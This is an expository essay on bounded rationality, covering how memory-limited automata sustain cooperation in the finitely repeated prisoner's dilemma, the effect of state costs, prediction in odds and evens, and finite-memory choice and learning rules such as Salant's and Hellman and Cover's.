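| Round 1 | 103 |
| Round 50 | 201 |
| Round 98 | 297 |
| Round 99 | 299 |
| Never | 300 |
| Round 100 (needs 100 states) | 301 |

Defecting in round 99 earns 4 and then 1, for a total of 5, while cooperating in both of the last two rounds earns 6. The only profitable deviation is to cooperate until round 100 and then defect, which no 99-state machine can do. Neither player therefore gains by switching, so mutual grim trigger is an equilibrium. With these payoffs, the same is true in a game of T rounds whenever both players have at least 2 and at most T − 1 states.

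This is the simplest case of the result in Neyman's paper *Bounded complexity justifies cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1985). The players still maximise their payoffs strictly and know everything about the game. The only new assumption is a limit on how complex their strategies can be.

Tit-for-tat also works. The University of Illinois course slides *Rationality and Complexity* use the example of a four-round game. Tit-for-tat isn't a best reply to itself in that game if a player can defect in round four, but with the payoffs above, it is a best reply if no machine has more than three states.

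Letting machines toss coins can undermine the simple equilibrium. Suppose a 99-state machine cooperates in states 1 to 98 and defects for good in state 99. Each round it moves up one state with probability 97/99 and otherwise stays put. Against grim trigger, it first defects in round 99 about 14% of the time, which loses a unit, and in round 100 about 27% of the time, which gains one. Otherwise the game ends before it defects. On average it gains about 0.13, so mutual grim trigger is no longer an equilibrium. A machine of this design can still gain with 67 states, but only a tiny amount. Neyman's results for larger machines use a different equilibrium, which he thinks probably survives if the machines can toss coins.

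### Seven bits

It is implausible that a player could manage 99 states but not 100. Counting to 100 and running a 99-state machine both take seven bits of memory. If memory comes in whole bits, a player has either at most 64 states or at least 128, so a seventh bit lets the player count to 100 and breaks the simple equilibrium. A calendar, or a screen showing the number of the current round, would let the player keep count without using any of this memory.

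If both players have 100 states and each knows exactly which deterministic machine the other is using, they must defect in every round, not only the last. A machine with 100 states can play any fixed list of 100 actions. A player can therefore switch to a list that matches the actions of its old machine until the last cooperative round and defects from that round on, so the original argument applies again.

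Once both players have T states or more, cooperation can survive only if at least one player's behavior is unpredictable, so that a fixed list of moves isn't good enough. Neyman's equilibrium for larger machines is therefore mixed, meaning that the players choose their machines at random.

### Filling up the other player's memory

Giving a player something else to remember can leave it with too few states to count the rounds. This is easiest to see when the players can talk. Zemel (1989) studied this case in *Small talk and cooperation*, using finite automata with a communication channel.

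Suppose the players can send each other a 0 or a 1 in every round, with no effect on payoffs. During the first ten rounds, player 1 sends ten bits chosen at random. From round 11 on, player 2 has to keep repeating these ten bits until the game ends. If player 2 makes a mistake or defects, player 1 defects forever. Player 2 likewise punishes any defection by player 1.

Player 2 needs 2,048 states for this. Receiving the message takes 1,023, one for each string of up to nine bits that may have arrived so far, including the empty string. Reciting takes another 1,024, one for each possible sequence of the next ten bits. The last state is for punishing player 1. To also recognize round 100, whatever the message, player 2's machine has to track the ten bits and the round number together, which takes about 85,000 states.

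Suppose player 2 has 2,100 states, 21 times the number of rounds. The recital leaves 52 states unused, but counting to the end takes more than 80 extra states for even one of the messages. Player 2 could free some states by giving up the ability to recite some other messages. But if player 1 sent one of those, player 2 would soon make a mistake and lose well over 100 units to the punishment. Defecting at the right moment gains at most two units, so player 2 does best to recite correctly and cooperate to the end.

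Player 1 knows the message, so it can check the recital and count the rounds with about a hundred states. It defects in round 100. Player 2 would gain by defecting first, in round 99, but cannot tell when that round comes. Player 1 totals 301 and player 2 totals 297, so one player's inability to count is enough to sustain cooperation.

If player 2 has many more states, player 1 can send a longer message. Neyman's game has no separate channel for messages, so the players must fill each other's memory with a prescribed pattern of cooperation and defection. The pattern lowers their payoffs somewhat, but in a long game it can take up a small share of the rounds.

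A message can't be longer than the game, so at one bit per round, 100 rounds allow at most 2^100 messages. A machine with many times that number of states could store any of them and also count the rounds. This suggests that the method fails only when the number of states grows exponentially with the length of the game.

### How large can the machines be?

Neyman proved in 1985 that players with limited memory can get close to the payoff for cooperation in equilibrium if the game is long enough. For every positive whole number k, there is a length T₀ such that if the game lasts T ≥ T₀ rounds and both players' limits lie between T^(1/k) and T^k states, some mixed equilibrium gives an average payoff within 1/k of the payoff for cooperation. With k = 4 and T = 10,000, the players may have anything from 10 to 10^16 states, if 10,000 rounds is long enough.

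In 1994 the computer scientists Christos Papadimitriou and Mihalis Yannakakis extended this to much larger machines. Halpern states their result for a game in which mutual cooperation pays 3. Choose a small number ε, and suppose at least one player has fewer than 2^(cT) states, where

c = ε / (12(1 + ε)).

Then, if T is large enough, there is an equilibrium in which each player averages more than 3 − ε per round. For ε = 0.1, the memory limit is one bit for every 132 rounds.

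Papadimitriou and Yannakakis also showed that if both players have at least 2^(T−1) states, the only equilibrium is to defect in every round. A machine with one state for each of the 2^T − 1 possible histories can carry out every strategy, so a limit of that size doesn't change the game. Their result requires only about half as many states.

| Limit on states in a game of T rounds | Result | Memory if T = 10,000 |
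|---|---|---|
| Both players have from 2 to T − 1 | Mutual grim trigger is an equilibrium, with an average of 3 each | 1 to 13 bits |
| Both have from T^(1/4) to T^4, and T is large enough | Some equilibrium comes within 1/4 of the cooperative payoff | 4 to 53 bits |
| At least one has fewer than 2^(T/132), and T is large enough | Some equilibrium gives each player more than 2.9 on average | Up to 75 bits for that player |
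| Both have at least 2^(T−1) | Both players defect in every round | 9,999 bits or more |

The gap between the last two rows is wide. If both players have 1,000 bits in a game of 10,000 rounds, neither of these two theorems shows whether they can average more than 2.9.

Neyman (1998), in *Finitely repeated games with finite automata*, extended the result to other two-player games and other payoffs. The machines can grow as the game gets longer, but the size limit on at least one player's machine must grow more slowly than any exponential function of the number of rounds. In the prisoner's dilemma, equilibrium payoffs can then get as close as desired to any feasible pair of averages that gives each player at least 1. For example, one player could average 3.5 and the other 1.5 if they alternate between mutual cooperation and rounds in which only the first player defects. The "folk theorem" of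 game theory gives the same set of payoffs for a game that never ends.

The theorems therefore show that cooperation is possible, but not that players will achieve it. "Always defect" needs only one state and is always a best reply to itself, so mutual defection remains an equilibrium whatever the limit on states.

### How far this answers the objection

In long games, these theorems are a good answer to the objection that counting takes little memory. Counting a million rounds takes 20 bits, but the players can still average more than 2.9 if one of them has 7,500 bits, provided that a million rounds is long enough for the theorem to apply. The number of bits a player needs before the limit stops mattering grows roughly in proportion to the length of the game, while the number needed for counting grows only with the logarithm of that length.

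*Perceptron versus automaton in the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma* (2010) reaches a similar conclusion for a game in which one player uses a finite automaton and the other uses a perceptron, which adds up weighted inputs and acts on whether the total passes a threshold. Cooperation in almost every round is an equilibrium if the machines are simple enough and the game is long enough, even when the automaton may have more than T states.

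The answer is much weaker for a game of 100 rounds. With ε = 0.1, Papadimitriou and Yannakakis's condition requires one player to have fewer than 1.7 states, which is too few even for grim trigger. A game must last more than about 1,380 rounds before their limit exceeds the number of rounds and so covers machines that can count them. The recited message works in 100 rounds, but only because talking doesn't lower the players' payoffs.

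Player 1 also has to know fairly precisely how much memory player 2 has. With 100 more states, player 2 could recite every message and still count to the end for one of them, and with 85,000 it could do so for all of them. In Neyman's model, the players can fit the pattern to the memory because the memory limits are part of the rules, which everyone knows. Two people outside such a model would have to guess each other's limits and then agree on an elaborate ritual whose only purpose is to keep them from counting. I would be surprised if much real cooperation came about this way.

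Giving machines access to the round number undermines cooperation more than giving them an extra bit of memory. Neyman suggests studying machines whose actions depend on both their state and the round number. We can change any such machine to defect from round 99 on, or from any other round, without adding a state. The argument about the last cooperative round then applies again, so both players defect in every round in every equilibrium, however few states they have. Filling up their memory doesn't prevent this, because the count isn't stored there. Player 2 could recite the message with the same 2,048 states and use the round number to decide when to defect.

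This assumes that the machine can look up the date without using extra states. A machine that has to read the date digit by digit needs extra states while it does so, and a suitable message might use those up too. But the theorems above don't cover either kind of machine.

### Turing machines with small programs

Megiddo and Wigderson (1986), in *On Play by Means of Computing Machines*, let the players use Turing machines, which can count the rounds on their tape. The tape is unlimited, but Chen (2010) notes in *Bounded Rationality, Strategy Simplification, and Equilibrium* that the number of states in the machine's control is limited. Megiddo and Wigderson still found equilibria that come close to full cooperation.

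A machine that counts rounds can defect in the last one only if its program also contains that round's number, T. If its rule table is too small to encode T in any form, the machine can count forever but can't identify the last round.

Grim trigger gives a simple example of how an inability to count can protect cooperation. Suppose every permitted rule table fits into 50 bits, so there are at most 2^50 of them. Against grim trigger, a machine with a given table first defects in one particular round or never defects. So there are at most 2^50 game lengths for which some machine first defects in the last round. Among games of up to 2^60 rounds, that is fewer than one length in a thousand. For every other length, a machine can only defect too early or not at all, so mutual grim trigger is an equilibrium if the permitted machines include it. The exceptions are lengths that a short program can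 produce, such as numbers with a simple pattern.

According to *Bounded rationality of restricted Turing machines*, Megiddo and Wigderson also showed that for any Turing machine playing a finitely repeated game, another Turing machine can easily compute a best reply. This is consistent with their result on cooperation, because the machine that computes the best reply may need more control states than the rules allow.

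A calendar that the machine has to read helps little here, because the machine can already keep one on its tape. The objection to a limit on states therefore doesn't apply to a limit on program size. But a limit on program size sustains cooperation only when T is too complicated for the program, and the number 100 takes only seven bits to write down. If someone announces T at the start, the players can also copy it onto their tapes, however complicated it is.

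So neither kind of limit does much to explain why two people would cooperate for most of a 100-round game when they can see the round number. David Kreps and colleagues had offered a different explanation in *Rational cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1982). In their account, the players can count but are unsure of each other's options, motives or behavior.

For example, suppose each player thinks the other follows grim trigger out of habit with probability p, and otherwise cooperates through round 99, as long as nobody has defected, and then defects in round 100. A player who defects in round 99 gets 4 and then 1, for a total of 5. A player who waits until round 100 gets 3 in round 99, and then 4 with probability p and 1 otherwise, for an expected total of 4 + 3p. If p is greater than 1/3, waiting is better, and both players cooperate for 99 rounds even though they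 know when the game will end.

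## What changes when memory is costly or one player has more of it?

A cap on states can protect cooperation by preventing players from counting to the last round. If each state in a player's machine instead lowers that player's payoff, cooperation tends to weaken, because players drop the states they don't use. These usually include the ones that carry out the threats that keep both sides cooperating.

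This is easiest to see in a game that goes on forever, where each player wants the highest long-run average payoff. The payoffs in each round are the same as before. Each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other player gets 0.

By the folk theorem, any pair of average payoffs the players can produce together is then an equilibrium payoff if each gets at least 1, the amount it can guarantee itself by always defecting. The players follow an agreed sequence of actions, and if one departs from it, the other punishes it. Restricting the players to finite machines changes very little. Rubinstein (1986) points out in *Finite Automata Play the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* that such machines can sustain all of these averages except those that need irrational proportions of the four outcomes.

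### Threats that nobody uses

Rubinstein then added a penalty for every state a player keeps, including states the machine never enters. The penalty is so small that no player would accept a lower average payoff to avoid it, but a player who can get the same average with fewer states will do so.

Under this rule, two grim triggers are no longer an equilibrium. They cooperate forever, so neither enters its punishing state. Player 1 can drop that state and always cooperate, which still earns 3 and saves a fee. Player 2 can then defect in every round and earn 4, while player 1 gets 0. Two tit-for-tat machines are not an equilibrium either, because neither ever uses the state in which it defects.

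Rubinstein compares this to social institutions and human abilities that people let decline when they don't use them regularly. His repair is to put the punishing state to use at the beginning of the game. Here is a two-state machine of this kind, which starts in state 1:

| State | Action | Next state if the opponent plays C | Next state if the opponent plays D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | D | 1 | 2 |
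| 2 | C | 2 | 1 |

Two copies both defect in round 1, move to state 2, and cooperate from then on. One-state machines do worse against it:

| Opponent | Round 1 (machine, opponent) | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Opponent's long-run average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A copy of the machine | D, D | C, C | C, C | C, C | 3 |
| Always cooperate | D, C | D, C | D, C | D, C | 0 |
| Always defect | D, D | C, D | D, D | C, D | 2.5 |

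More states don't help either. Against this machine, an opponent can cooperate forever in state 2 and earn 3 a round, cooperate forever in state 1 and earn 0, or keep defecting and earn 4 and 1 in alternate rounds. Any other way of playing earns a weighted average of these payoffs. Since an opponent can earn at most 3 a round and needs two states to do it, two copies of the machine are an equilibrium.

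The machine has to stay in state 1 until the opponent defects. If it moved on after any action, a one-state opponent that always cooperated would lose only the first round and then earn 3 forever. The punishment must also be severe enough. If a lone defector got 5 or more, a one-state opponent could earn at least 3 by always defecting, and the machine would need a longer punishment.

Suppose each state in a machine reduces a player's payoff by c per round. With these payoffs, two players who both use the repaired machine earn 3 − 2c each, and a player who switches to always defecting earns 2.5 − c. Keeping both states is therefore worthwhile as long as c is at most 0.5. Two grim triggers, however, are not an equilibrium for any c above zero.

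But the repair works only if the players can't change their machines during the game. From round 2 on, state 1 is an unused threat again, and either player would gain by dropping it. Rubinstein therefore also studied a stricter kind of equilibrium, in which no player wants to change its machine at any point in the game. Mutual cooperation can't occur in such an equilibrium. Either both players defect permanently and get 1 each, or they take turns defecting against each other.

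Taking turns works because the threat uses a state that the machine needs anyway. Suppose a machine defects in its first state until the other player cooperates, then cooperates once in its second state and goes back. If two players use this machine, one starting in the first state and the other in the second, each gets 4 and 0 in alternate rounds, an average of 2. A player who refuses to cooperate when its turn comes gets 1 per round from then on. One who always cooperates averages 1.5.

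### How far a small fee shrinks the folk theorem

Rubinstein and Abreu (1988), in *The Structure of Nash Equilibrium in Repeated Games with Finite Automata*, returned to the weaker requirement that no player wants to change its machine before the game starts. That requirement allows mutual cooperation, as the repaired machine shows, but still rules out most of the folk theorem's payoffs. *Bounded Computational Capacity Equilibrium* breaks their argument into three steps.

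In equilibrium, the two machines must have the same number of states and use all of them. If player 1's machine has m states, player 2 never needs more than m for a best reply, because it can use one state for each of player 1's. The same is true with the players swapped. Neither player keeps more states than it needs, because each prefers the smaller of two machines that earn the same payoff.

A machine also can't return to a state before it has finished a full cycle. Suppose player 1's machine is in the same state in rounds 50 and 60 of a longer cycle. Player 2 could then repeat rounds 50 to 59 forever or skip them. If player 2's average payoff in those rounds were higher than its average over the whole cycle, repeating them would increase its payoff. If it were lower, skipping them would. If the two averages were equal, player 2 could skip those rounds and use fewer states without reducing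 its payoff.

Finally, if one player takes the same action in two rounds of the cycle, the other player must also take the same action in both. Suppose player 1 cooperates in both rounds, while player 2 cooperates in one and defects in the other. Player 1 could then use a single state for both rounds and let player 2's action determine which state comes next. In the prisoner's dilemma, a cycle can therefore mix mutual cooperation with mutual defection, or mix the two outcomes in which only one player defects, but it can't combine outcomes from both pairs.

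Equilibrium payoffs must therefore lie on one of two lines, which Rubinstein and Abreu call the "diagonals" of the payoff matrix. One line runs from (1, 1) to (3, 3), and the other from (1, 3) to (3, 1). The folk theorem allows a four-sided area with corners at (1, 1), (1, 3⅔), (3, 3) and (3⅔, 1). They call the change a "striking discontinuity" because even the smallest fee reduces this area to the two lines.

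For example, the folk theorem allows player 1 to average 7/6 and player 2 to average 19/6. They can get these averages from a six-round cycle with one round of mutual defection, two of mutual cooperation, and three in which only player 2 defects. But player 1 cooperates in five of these rounds, and player 2 doesn't act the same way in all five. Player 1 could use one fewer state, so this isn't an equilibrium.

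### What if the fee is real and the machines are hidden?

The 2014 revision of *Bounded Computational Capacity Equilibrium* subtracts a real fee, c times the number of states in the player's machine, from each player's average payoff. If the players choose their machines without randomising, a small fee does not change the two lines. If they can randomise, the folk theorem holds again. Any pair of average payoffs that the players can produce together and that gives each more than 1 is a limit of equilibrium payoffs as c approaches zero, and the total fee also approaches zero.

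To reach the six-round cycle, the players first defect together for k³ rounds, which uses their punishing states. Then they alternate between k rounds of mutual cooperation and k rounds of mutual defection for a long time. Finally, they play the cycle, saving states by reusing some from the alternating phase. The 2010 version of *Bounded Computational Capacity Equilibrium* compares the three phases to two strangers exchanging threats, making small talk and getting down to business.

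A reused state has to accept either action from the opponent, because the right action depends on the phase. An opponent who knew which states were reused could deviate from the cycle in those states without being punished, so each player chooses at random which states to reuse. If the opponent tries to find them by guessing, almost every wrong guess restarts the k³ rounds of punishment. The opponent also needs extra states to get through each punishment.

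The fee has to be high enough to make this search unprofitable but low enough that the machines are still worth having. With k = 400, the two machines have 64,320,401 and 64,320,404 states, and the paper's bounds allow a fee between about 4.7 and 6.5 ten-billionths of a unit per state. Each player then spends three or four hundredths of a unit per round on memory. If memory were free, a player could use a machine large enough to search for the reused states, so the fee helps the players keep to the cycle in this arrangement.

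At one round a day, the opening threats alone would last about 175,000 years. This doesn't lower the players' long-run average payoffs, because no finite number of rounds can affect them, but it makes the arrangement a poor description of how people cooperate.

Rubinstein and Abreu had also doubted that players who value simplicity would randomise, since randomising is itself complicated. The response in the 2010 version is that the player who chooses a machine need not be the one who runs it. An employer may train a salesperson to follow fixed rules, and the salesperson then meets buyers whose employers have trained them to follow various rules. To the salesperson, a buyer's rules are random even if each buyer follows simple ones.

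Chen instead changes how players simplify their machines. In his "lean equilibrium", a player drops a state only if the result is still an equilibrium in terms of payoffs. Two grim triggers form a lean equilibrium, because a player who dropped the punishing state would give the other a reason to defect. Chen's players look one step further ahead than Rubinstein's. He also mentions a measure by Banks and Sundaram that accounts for how much a machine must monitor its opponent.

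### How much larger must a machine be to predict its opponent?

A player who knows the opponent's machine gains nothing from having more states than the opponent, since a best reply never needs more states than that machine has. Extra memory can help when the opponent's machine is unknown, most clearly in zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss.

In odds and evens, each player picks 0 or 1. Player 2 wins a unit from player 1 if the numbers match and loses a unit if they differ. In a single round, each player does best by tossing a fair coin, and each averages zero.

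Now suppose they play forever, and player 1 has n states. Player 1 can toss a coin n times in advance, write the results into its rule table, and repeat this list forever. An opponent with unlimited memory could copy the list during the first pass and win every later round. But an opponent needs 2^n states to be able to remember any list of n results.

Ben-Porath (1993), in *Repeated Games with Finite Automata*, proved that as both machines grow, player 2's average gain from having more memory falls to zero unless the number of its states grows exponentially with n, the number of states in player 1's machine. Even n^100 states are too few once n is large enough. In the proof, player 1 repeatedly plays through a random list of actions. When n is large, nearly every such list does well against player 2's machine, whichever state that machine is in when a pass through the list begins.

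Abraham Neyman and Daijiro Okada later developed a measure called strategic entropy. Entropy measures uncertainty in bits, and a fair coin toss has one bit. The strategic entropy of a randomised strategy is the uncertainty it creates about the course of play against whichever opponent strategy makes that uncertainty greatest. Makarov (2020), in *Playing odds and evens with finite automata*, notes that this measure extends some results about finite machines to wider classes of strategies.

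Counting uncertainty in this way gives a simple limit on prediction. Player 1's list contains n bits. Player 2 starts each pass in one of m states, so it carries over at most log₂ m bits from earlier passes, and at least n − log₂ m bits are still uncertain. Suppose it predicts a fraction p of the numbers correctly. Anyone who knew its machine and its state at the start of the pass could reconstruct the list from a record of which predictions were wrong, and such a record contains at most nH(p) bits. Therefore

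H(p) ≥ 1 − (log₂ m)/n, where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

The table gives the resulting limits when player 1 has 1,000 states.

| Player 2's states | Memory in bits | Most it can predict | Most it can gain per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 56% | 0.12 |
| 1,000,000 | 20 | 58% | 0.17 |
| 2^500 | 500 | 89% | 0.78 |
| 2^900 | 900 | 98.7% | 0.97 |
| 2^1000 | 1,000 | 100% | 1 |

These are upper limits that player 2 may not be able to reach. In *Complexity and Effective Prediction*, Neyman and Spencer (2008) left open how much a machine of intermediate size can predict, but they showed that the final approach to full prediction is gradual. With about 1.999^n states, player 2 wins nearly every round, but by the formula above, it must make at least one mistake in about 22,000 rounds.

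Player 1's machine may also react to what player 2 does, so player 1 isn't restricted to lists. If player 1 has one state, it can only play 0 forever or 1 forever, and two states are enough for player 2 to beat it. Player 2 starts with 0, keeps its number while it wins, and switches if it loses, so it loses at most one round.

Ben-Porath's method applies the same idea to larger opponents. Player 2's machine contains a list of every possible n-state opponent and starts by playing as if it faced the first. After a loss, it rules that opponent out and moves on to the next. Once it reaches its actual opponent, it never loses again. For n = 10, there are about 10^24 possible opponents, and the method allows for about 10^25 states.

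Makarov shows that player 2 only has to know what player 1 will do while player 1 keeps losing, not player 1's whole machine, because player 1's response to winning stops mattering once player 2 wins every round. For n = 10, this reduces the list to at most about 20,000 entries.

With the shorter list, player 2 no longer knows which state player 1 is in after a wrong guess. Makarov therefore repeats each entry many times, arranges the copies in random order, and proves that at least one order beats every opponent, without identifying it. Player 2 then needs at most 2^n times a polynomial in n states. For n = 10, his bounds allow up to about 900 million states, and he proves that player 2 needs at least 990, because it has to match every repeating pattern of ten numbers and the loops that match different patterns can't share states.

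The number of states grows exponentially, but 2^1000 states take only 1,000 bits of memory, less than a text message. Player 2 has to hold player 1's list of 1,000 numbers in working memory, while player 1 has the list built into its program. An ordinary computer could do what player 2 has to do, so the theorem protects a small machine only against opponents with very little memory.

The time it takes to learn an opponent's behavior needn't be a serious obstacle either. According to Neyman and Spencer, a sufficiently large machine can predict almost all the moves of an n-state opponent if the game lasts much longer than n log n rounds, which is about 10,000 rounds for an opponent with 1,000 states.

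Ben-Porath also applied his result to games in which the players have some interests in common. If players with machines of limited size may randomise and neither machine is exponentially larger than the other, the equilibrium payoffs of a two-player game approach those of the folk theorem as the machines grow. A player whose opponent has an exponentially larger machine may get a lower payoff, because it can no longer protect itself by being unpredictable. This doesn't matter in the prisoner's dilemma, where a player who always defects gets at least 1 even if the opponent predicts every move.

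### When the smaller player gains

In some games, the limited player can do better than its unlimited opponent. *Bounded Versus Unbounded Rationality* (Itzhak Gilboa and Dov Samet, 1989) studies the case where the limited player has to use a connected machine, one that the opponent can lead from any state to any other. The unlimited player then has a dominant strategy, meaning one that does at least as well as any other against every connected machine. It can test the machine to find out how it works, steer it to whichever state it wants, and play the best reply from then on. The tests don't lower its long-run average payoff.

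The limited player can take advantage of this by choosing a machine whose best reply suits itself. A three-state machine is enough in the prisoner's dilemma:

| State | Action | Next state if the opponent plays C | Next state if the opponent plays D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | D | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | C | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | D | 1 | 3 |

An opponent that always cooperates gets 0 and 3 in alternate rounds, an average of 1.5. If it defects whenever the machine cooperates, it has to cooperate twice before the machine cooperates again, and averages 4/3. If it always defects, it gets 1. The best reply is therefore to cooperate in every round, which gives the machine an average of 3.5. Larger machines can get arbitrarily close to 3⅔ and leave the opponent barely more than 1. Gilboa and Samet say the weaker player can "blackmail" the stronger one.

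The limited player would also keep the threat in state 3 despite a small fee, although the machine doesn't use it once the opponent has settled on cooperation. If the limited player dropped the state and went back to state 1 after a defection, the opponent would discover this through testing and start defecting in state 2. The limited player's average would then fall from 3.5 to 2. A player using grim trigger would drop its unused state to save the fee, because another grim trigger never tests it.

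The limited player can't gain this way in a zero-sum game, because no outcome hurts both players. Gilboa and Samet show that in such a game the unlimited player can force any finite machine down to the payoff the machine could guarantee if its opponent always knew its next move. In odds and evens, the machine therefore loses almost every round.

The unlimited player may also have no dominant strategy if the machine isn't connected. Grim trigger punishes a defection in round 1 forever. Another machine might cooperate in round 1 and then defect forever unless the opponent defected in that round. Both machines make the same first move, but no first action by the unlimited player is right against both. Testing the machine is no longer harmless, because one wrong action can do permanent damage.

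The limited player gains only because it has committed to a machine while its opponent remains free to adapt. An unlimited player could give up that freedom by sending a simple machine to play in its place. If both players sent the three-state machine above, each machine would defect in state 1 until the other cooperated, so both would earn 1 per round forever.

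## What does limited memory cost an agent acting alone?

An agent acting alone gains more from extra memory in some tasks than in others, and the first few memory states often bring most of the gain. When the agent has too little memory for the ideal policy, the best policy it can carry out can look biased. For example, the agent may favour items near the top of a list or stick to a first impression.

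### Choosing from a list

In 1981, American Airlines found that travel agents booked the first flight on their screen 53 percent of the time. Salant (2011) begins *Procedural Analysis of Choice Rules with Applications to Bounded Rationality* with this case and asks how a shortage of memory states might produce such order effects.

Salant's machine reads a list one item at a time. After each item, it either stops and makes a choice or moves to its next state and reads on. If the list ends before the machine stops, it has to choose then. It can always choose the item it has just read, so it needs states only to remember earlier items.

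Suppose only five items can appear, worth 1 to 5. A machine that always picks the best one has to remember the best item so far. It can stop when it sees a 5, so it needs four states, one each for a best item of 1, 2, 3 or 4, and it can start in the state for 1. A "satisficer", a term from the economist Herbert Simon, takes the first item that is good enough, or the last item if none is. This takes one state, because the satisficer would already have stopped if an earlier item had been good enough. Here both machines read the same list, and the satisficer accepts a 4 or a 5:

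| Item | 2 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximiser | Remembers 2 | Remembers 4 | Remembers 4 | Takes 5 | |
| Satisficer | Reads on | Takes 4 | | | |

If the list is reversed (3, 5, 1, 4, 2), both choose the 5. The order therefore affects only the satisficer's choice.

Salant proves that choosing the best item from a list takes n − 1 states when there are n possible items, and that any rule with fewer states sometimes chooses differently when two items swap places. Consider a rule whose choices never depend on order. It can stop immediately after reading the first item for at most one of the n items, because if it did so for two, it would choose whichever came first. Each of the other items needs its own state. Suppose a 2 and a 3 led to the same state, and the rule prefers the 3. The machine would have to output 3 for the list 3, 2. But it would then also output 3 for the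 list 2, 2, which contains no 3.

Here n is the number of items that could appear on the list, not the length of the list. With 1,000 possible flights, maximising takes 999 states, or ten bits, which is just enough to store the number of one flight. Any travel agent can remember that much, so their preference for the first flight probably has more to do with the effort of reading further, which Salant acknowledges his measure leaves out.

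A shortage of states also costs little here. Suppose each item on the list is equally likely to be any of the five, and the list ends after each item with probability 1/5. The best machines of each size then do as follows, taking the last item if they have neither stopped nor remembered anything better:

| States | Best rule | Average value of the choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Stop at a 4 or 5 | 3.92 |
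| 2 | Stop at a 5, remember a 4 | 4.09 |
| 3 | Stop at a 5, remember a 3 or 4 | 4.15 |
| 4 | Maximise | 4.16 |

Someone who always takes the first item averages 3, so a single state used well brings about four-fifths of the possible gain.

These rules are cases of a general result. Salant proves that, for lists of this kind, the best machine with K states fully ranks K − 1 items and satisfices among the others, with a standard that rises as it finds better items to remember. Moving an item towards the front generally makes the machine more likely to take it, but the machine may take an item at the end of the list that it would have ignored in the middle. A longer list can lead to a worse choice. The one-state machine takes the 3 from a list that contains only a 3, but it takes the 1 if a 1 follows.

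### Learning from weak evidence

Remembering one good item is easier than adding up many pieces of weak evidence. Suppose a coin lands heads either 60% or 40% of the time, and the two rates are equally likely at the start. An agent watches endless tosses and keeps a current guess about which rate is correct. With unlimited memory, it could count heads and tails and become practically certain.

Hellman and Cover (1970), in *Learning with Finite Memory*, worked out how well a machine with m states can do. If the two hypotheses have prior probabilities π₀ and π₁, the lower limit on its long-run error rate is

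P* = (2√(π₀π₁γ^(m−1)) − 1) / (γ^(m−1) − 1).

The number γ measures how far apart the strongest pieces of evidence for the two hypotheses are. Heads is 1.5 times as likely with the first coin as with the second, and tails is 2/3 times as likely, so γ = 1.5 ÷ 2/3 = 2.25. The formula applies unless one hypothesis starts more than γ^(m−1) times as likely as the other. When the two are equally likely, it simplifies to

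P* = 1/(1 + γ^((m−1)/2)).

With five states this is 1/(1 + 2.25²) = 1/6.0625, or about 0.165, so the agent will still be wrong about one time in six however long it watches the coin.

The obvious five-state machine moves up one state after heads and down one after tails, and stays put when it can't go further. It guesses the heads-biased coin in states 4 and 5, guesses the tails-biased coin in states 1 and 2, and guesses at random in state 3. Its error rate is 27.5%. It does better if heads moves it out of state 1, and tails out of state 5, only with some small probability.

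| Chance of leaving an end state after contrary evidence | Long-run error |
|---|---|
| 1 | 27.5% |
| 0.1 | 18.6% |
| 0.01 | 16.7% |
| Approaching 0 | Approaching 16.5% |
| 0 | 30.8% |

The end states give the strongest evidence of the coin's bias. In the long run, the machine is in state 5 about five times as often with the heads-biased coin as with the tails-biased one. The ratio is only 2.25 for state 4 and 1 for state 3. A machine that rarely leaves the end states therefore makes nearly all its guesses where they are most reliable. But if it never leaves them, its guess is fixed once it reaches either end. A machine that starts in the middle reaches an end as soon as heads or tails leads by two tosses, which is much weaker evidence.

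There is therefore no best five-state machine for this coin. A smaller positive chance of leaving is always better, but zero is much worse, as in the waiting game with a coin of any bias. Hellman and Cover show that machines can generally approach the limit P* but not reach it, and that they need randomisation to get close. With two states, however, a machine that remembers only the last toss reaches the limit of 40%.

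A machine that very rarely leaves its end states is also slow to correct a mistake. If the chance of leaving is 0.01, a machine at the wrong end takes about 400 tosses on average to reach the other end.

*On Memory Saved by Randomization* (Hellman and Cover, 1971) proves that for any number of states, there are problems in which every deterministic machine of that size does little better than guessing, while a randomised machine with two states is almost always right. Suppose a machine must tell which of two coins is being tossed, where the first lands heads once in 10,000 tosses and the second once in 100 million. A two-state machine can switch to "first coin" after any head, and back to "second coin" after a tail with probability one in a million. It is wrong about 1% of the time. A small deterministic machine receives almost nothing but tails, so it either loses its record of a rare head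 within a few tosses or has no good way to erase it.

For any given pair of coins, a deterministic machine can make up for this with a fixed multiple of the number of states. Berg, Ordentlich and Shayevitz show in *Binary Hypothesis Testing with Deterministic Finite-Memory Decision Rules* that no single multiple is enough for all pairs. They also cite Cover's earlier four-state machine, whose error approaches zero because its rules change with the number of the toss. As with a calendar in the waiting game, something outside the machine has to keep count, which takes unlimited memory.

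### First impressions

The sticky end states resemble confirmation bias. Wilson (2014) argues in *Bounded Memory and Biases in Information Processing* that this bias and similar habits can be the best possible use of a limited memory.

In the working-paper version, Wilson (2003) considers an agent that has to make one decision, at a moment it can't foresee. In each period, there is a small probability η that the time has come. Otherwise the agent receives another signal, which points to the truth with probability ρ. A correct decision pays 1 and a wrong one 0. With at least three memory states and a small η, the best rule is to leave the end states with a probability close to zero, though still much larger than η. As η shrinks, the expected payoff approaches

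1/(1 + ((1 − ρ)/ρ)^(N−1))

for N states. With ρ = 0.6 and five states this is 0.835, which matches Hellman and Cover's error of 0.165.

Wilson also describes how such an agent behaves over short stretches. An agent with three states starts in the middle, and its first signal moves it to one end. It then ignores nearly every signal that points the other way, perhaps for a long time. Someone who watched it receive only ten signals would conclude that a single one had closed its mind.

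The same evidence can also move two agents' beliefs further apart. Suppose each agent has four memory states, with states 1 and 2 favouring hypothesis L and states 3 and 4 favouring hypothesis H. One starts in state 2 and the other in state 3, and both receive a signal for L followed by two for H. The first agent moves to state 1 and most likely stays there despite the two signals for H. The second moves down to 2, then up to 3 and 4. Each ends up more convinced of the hypothesis it already favoured.

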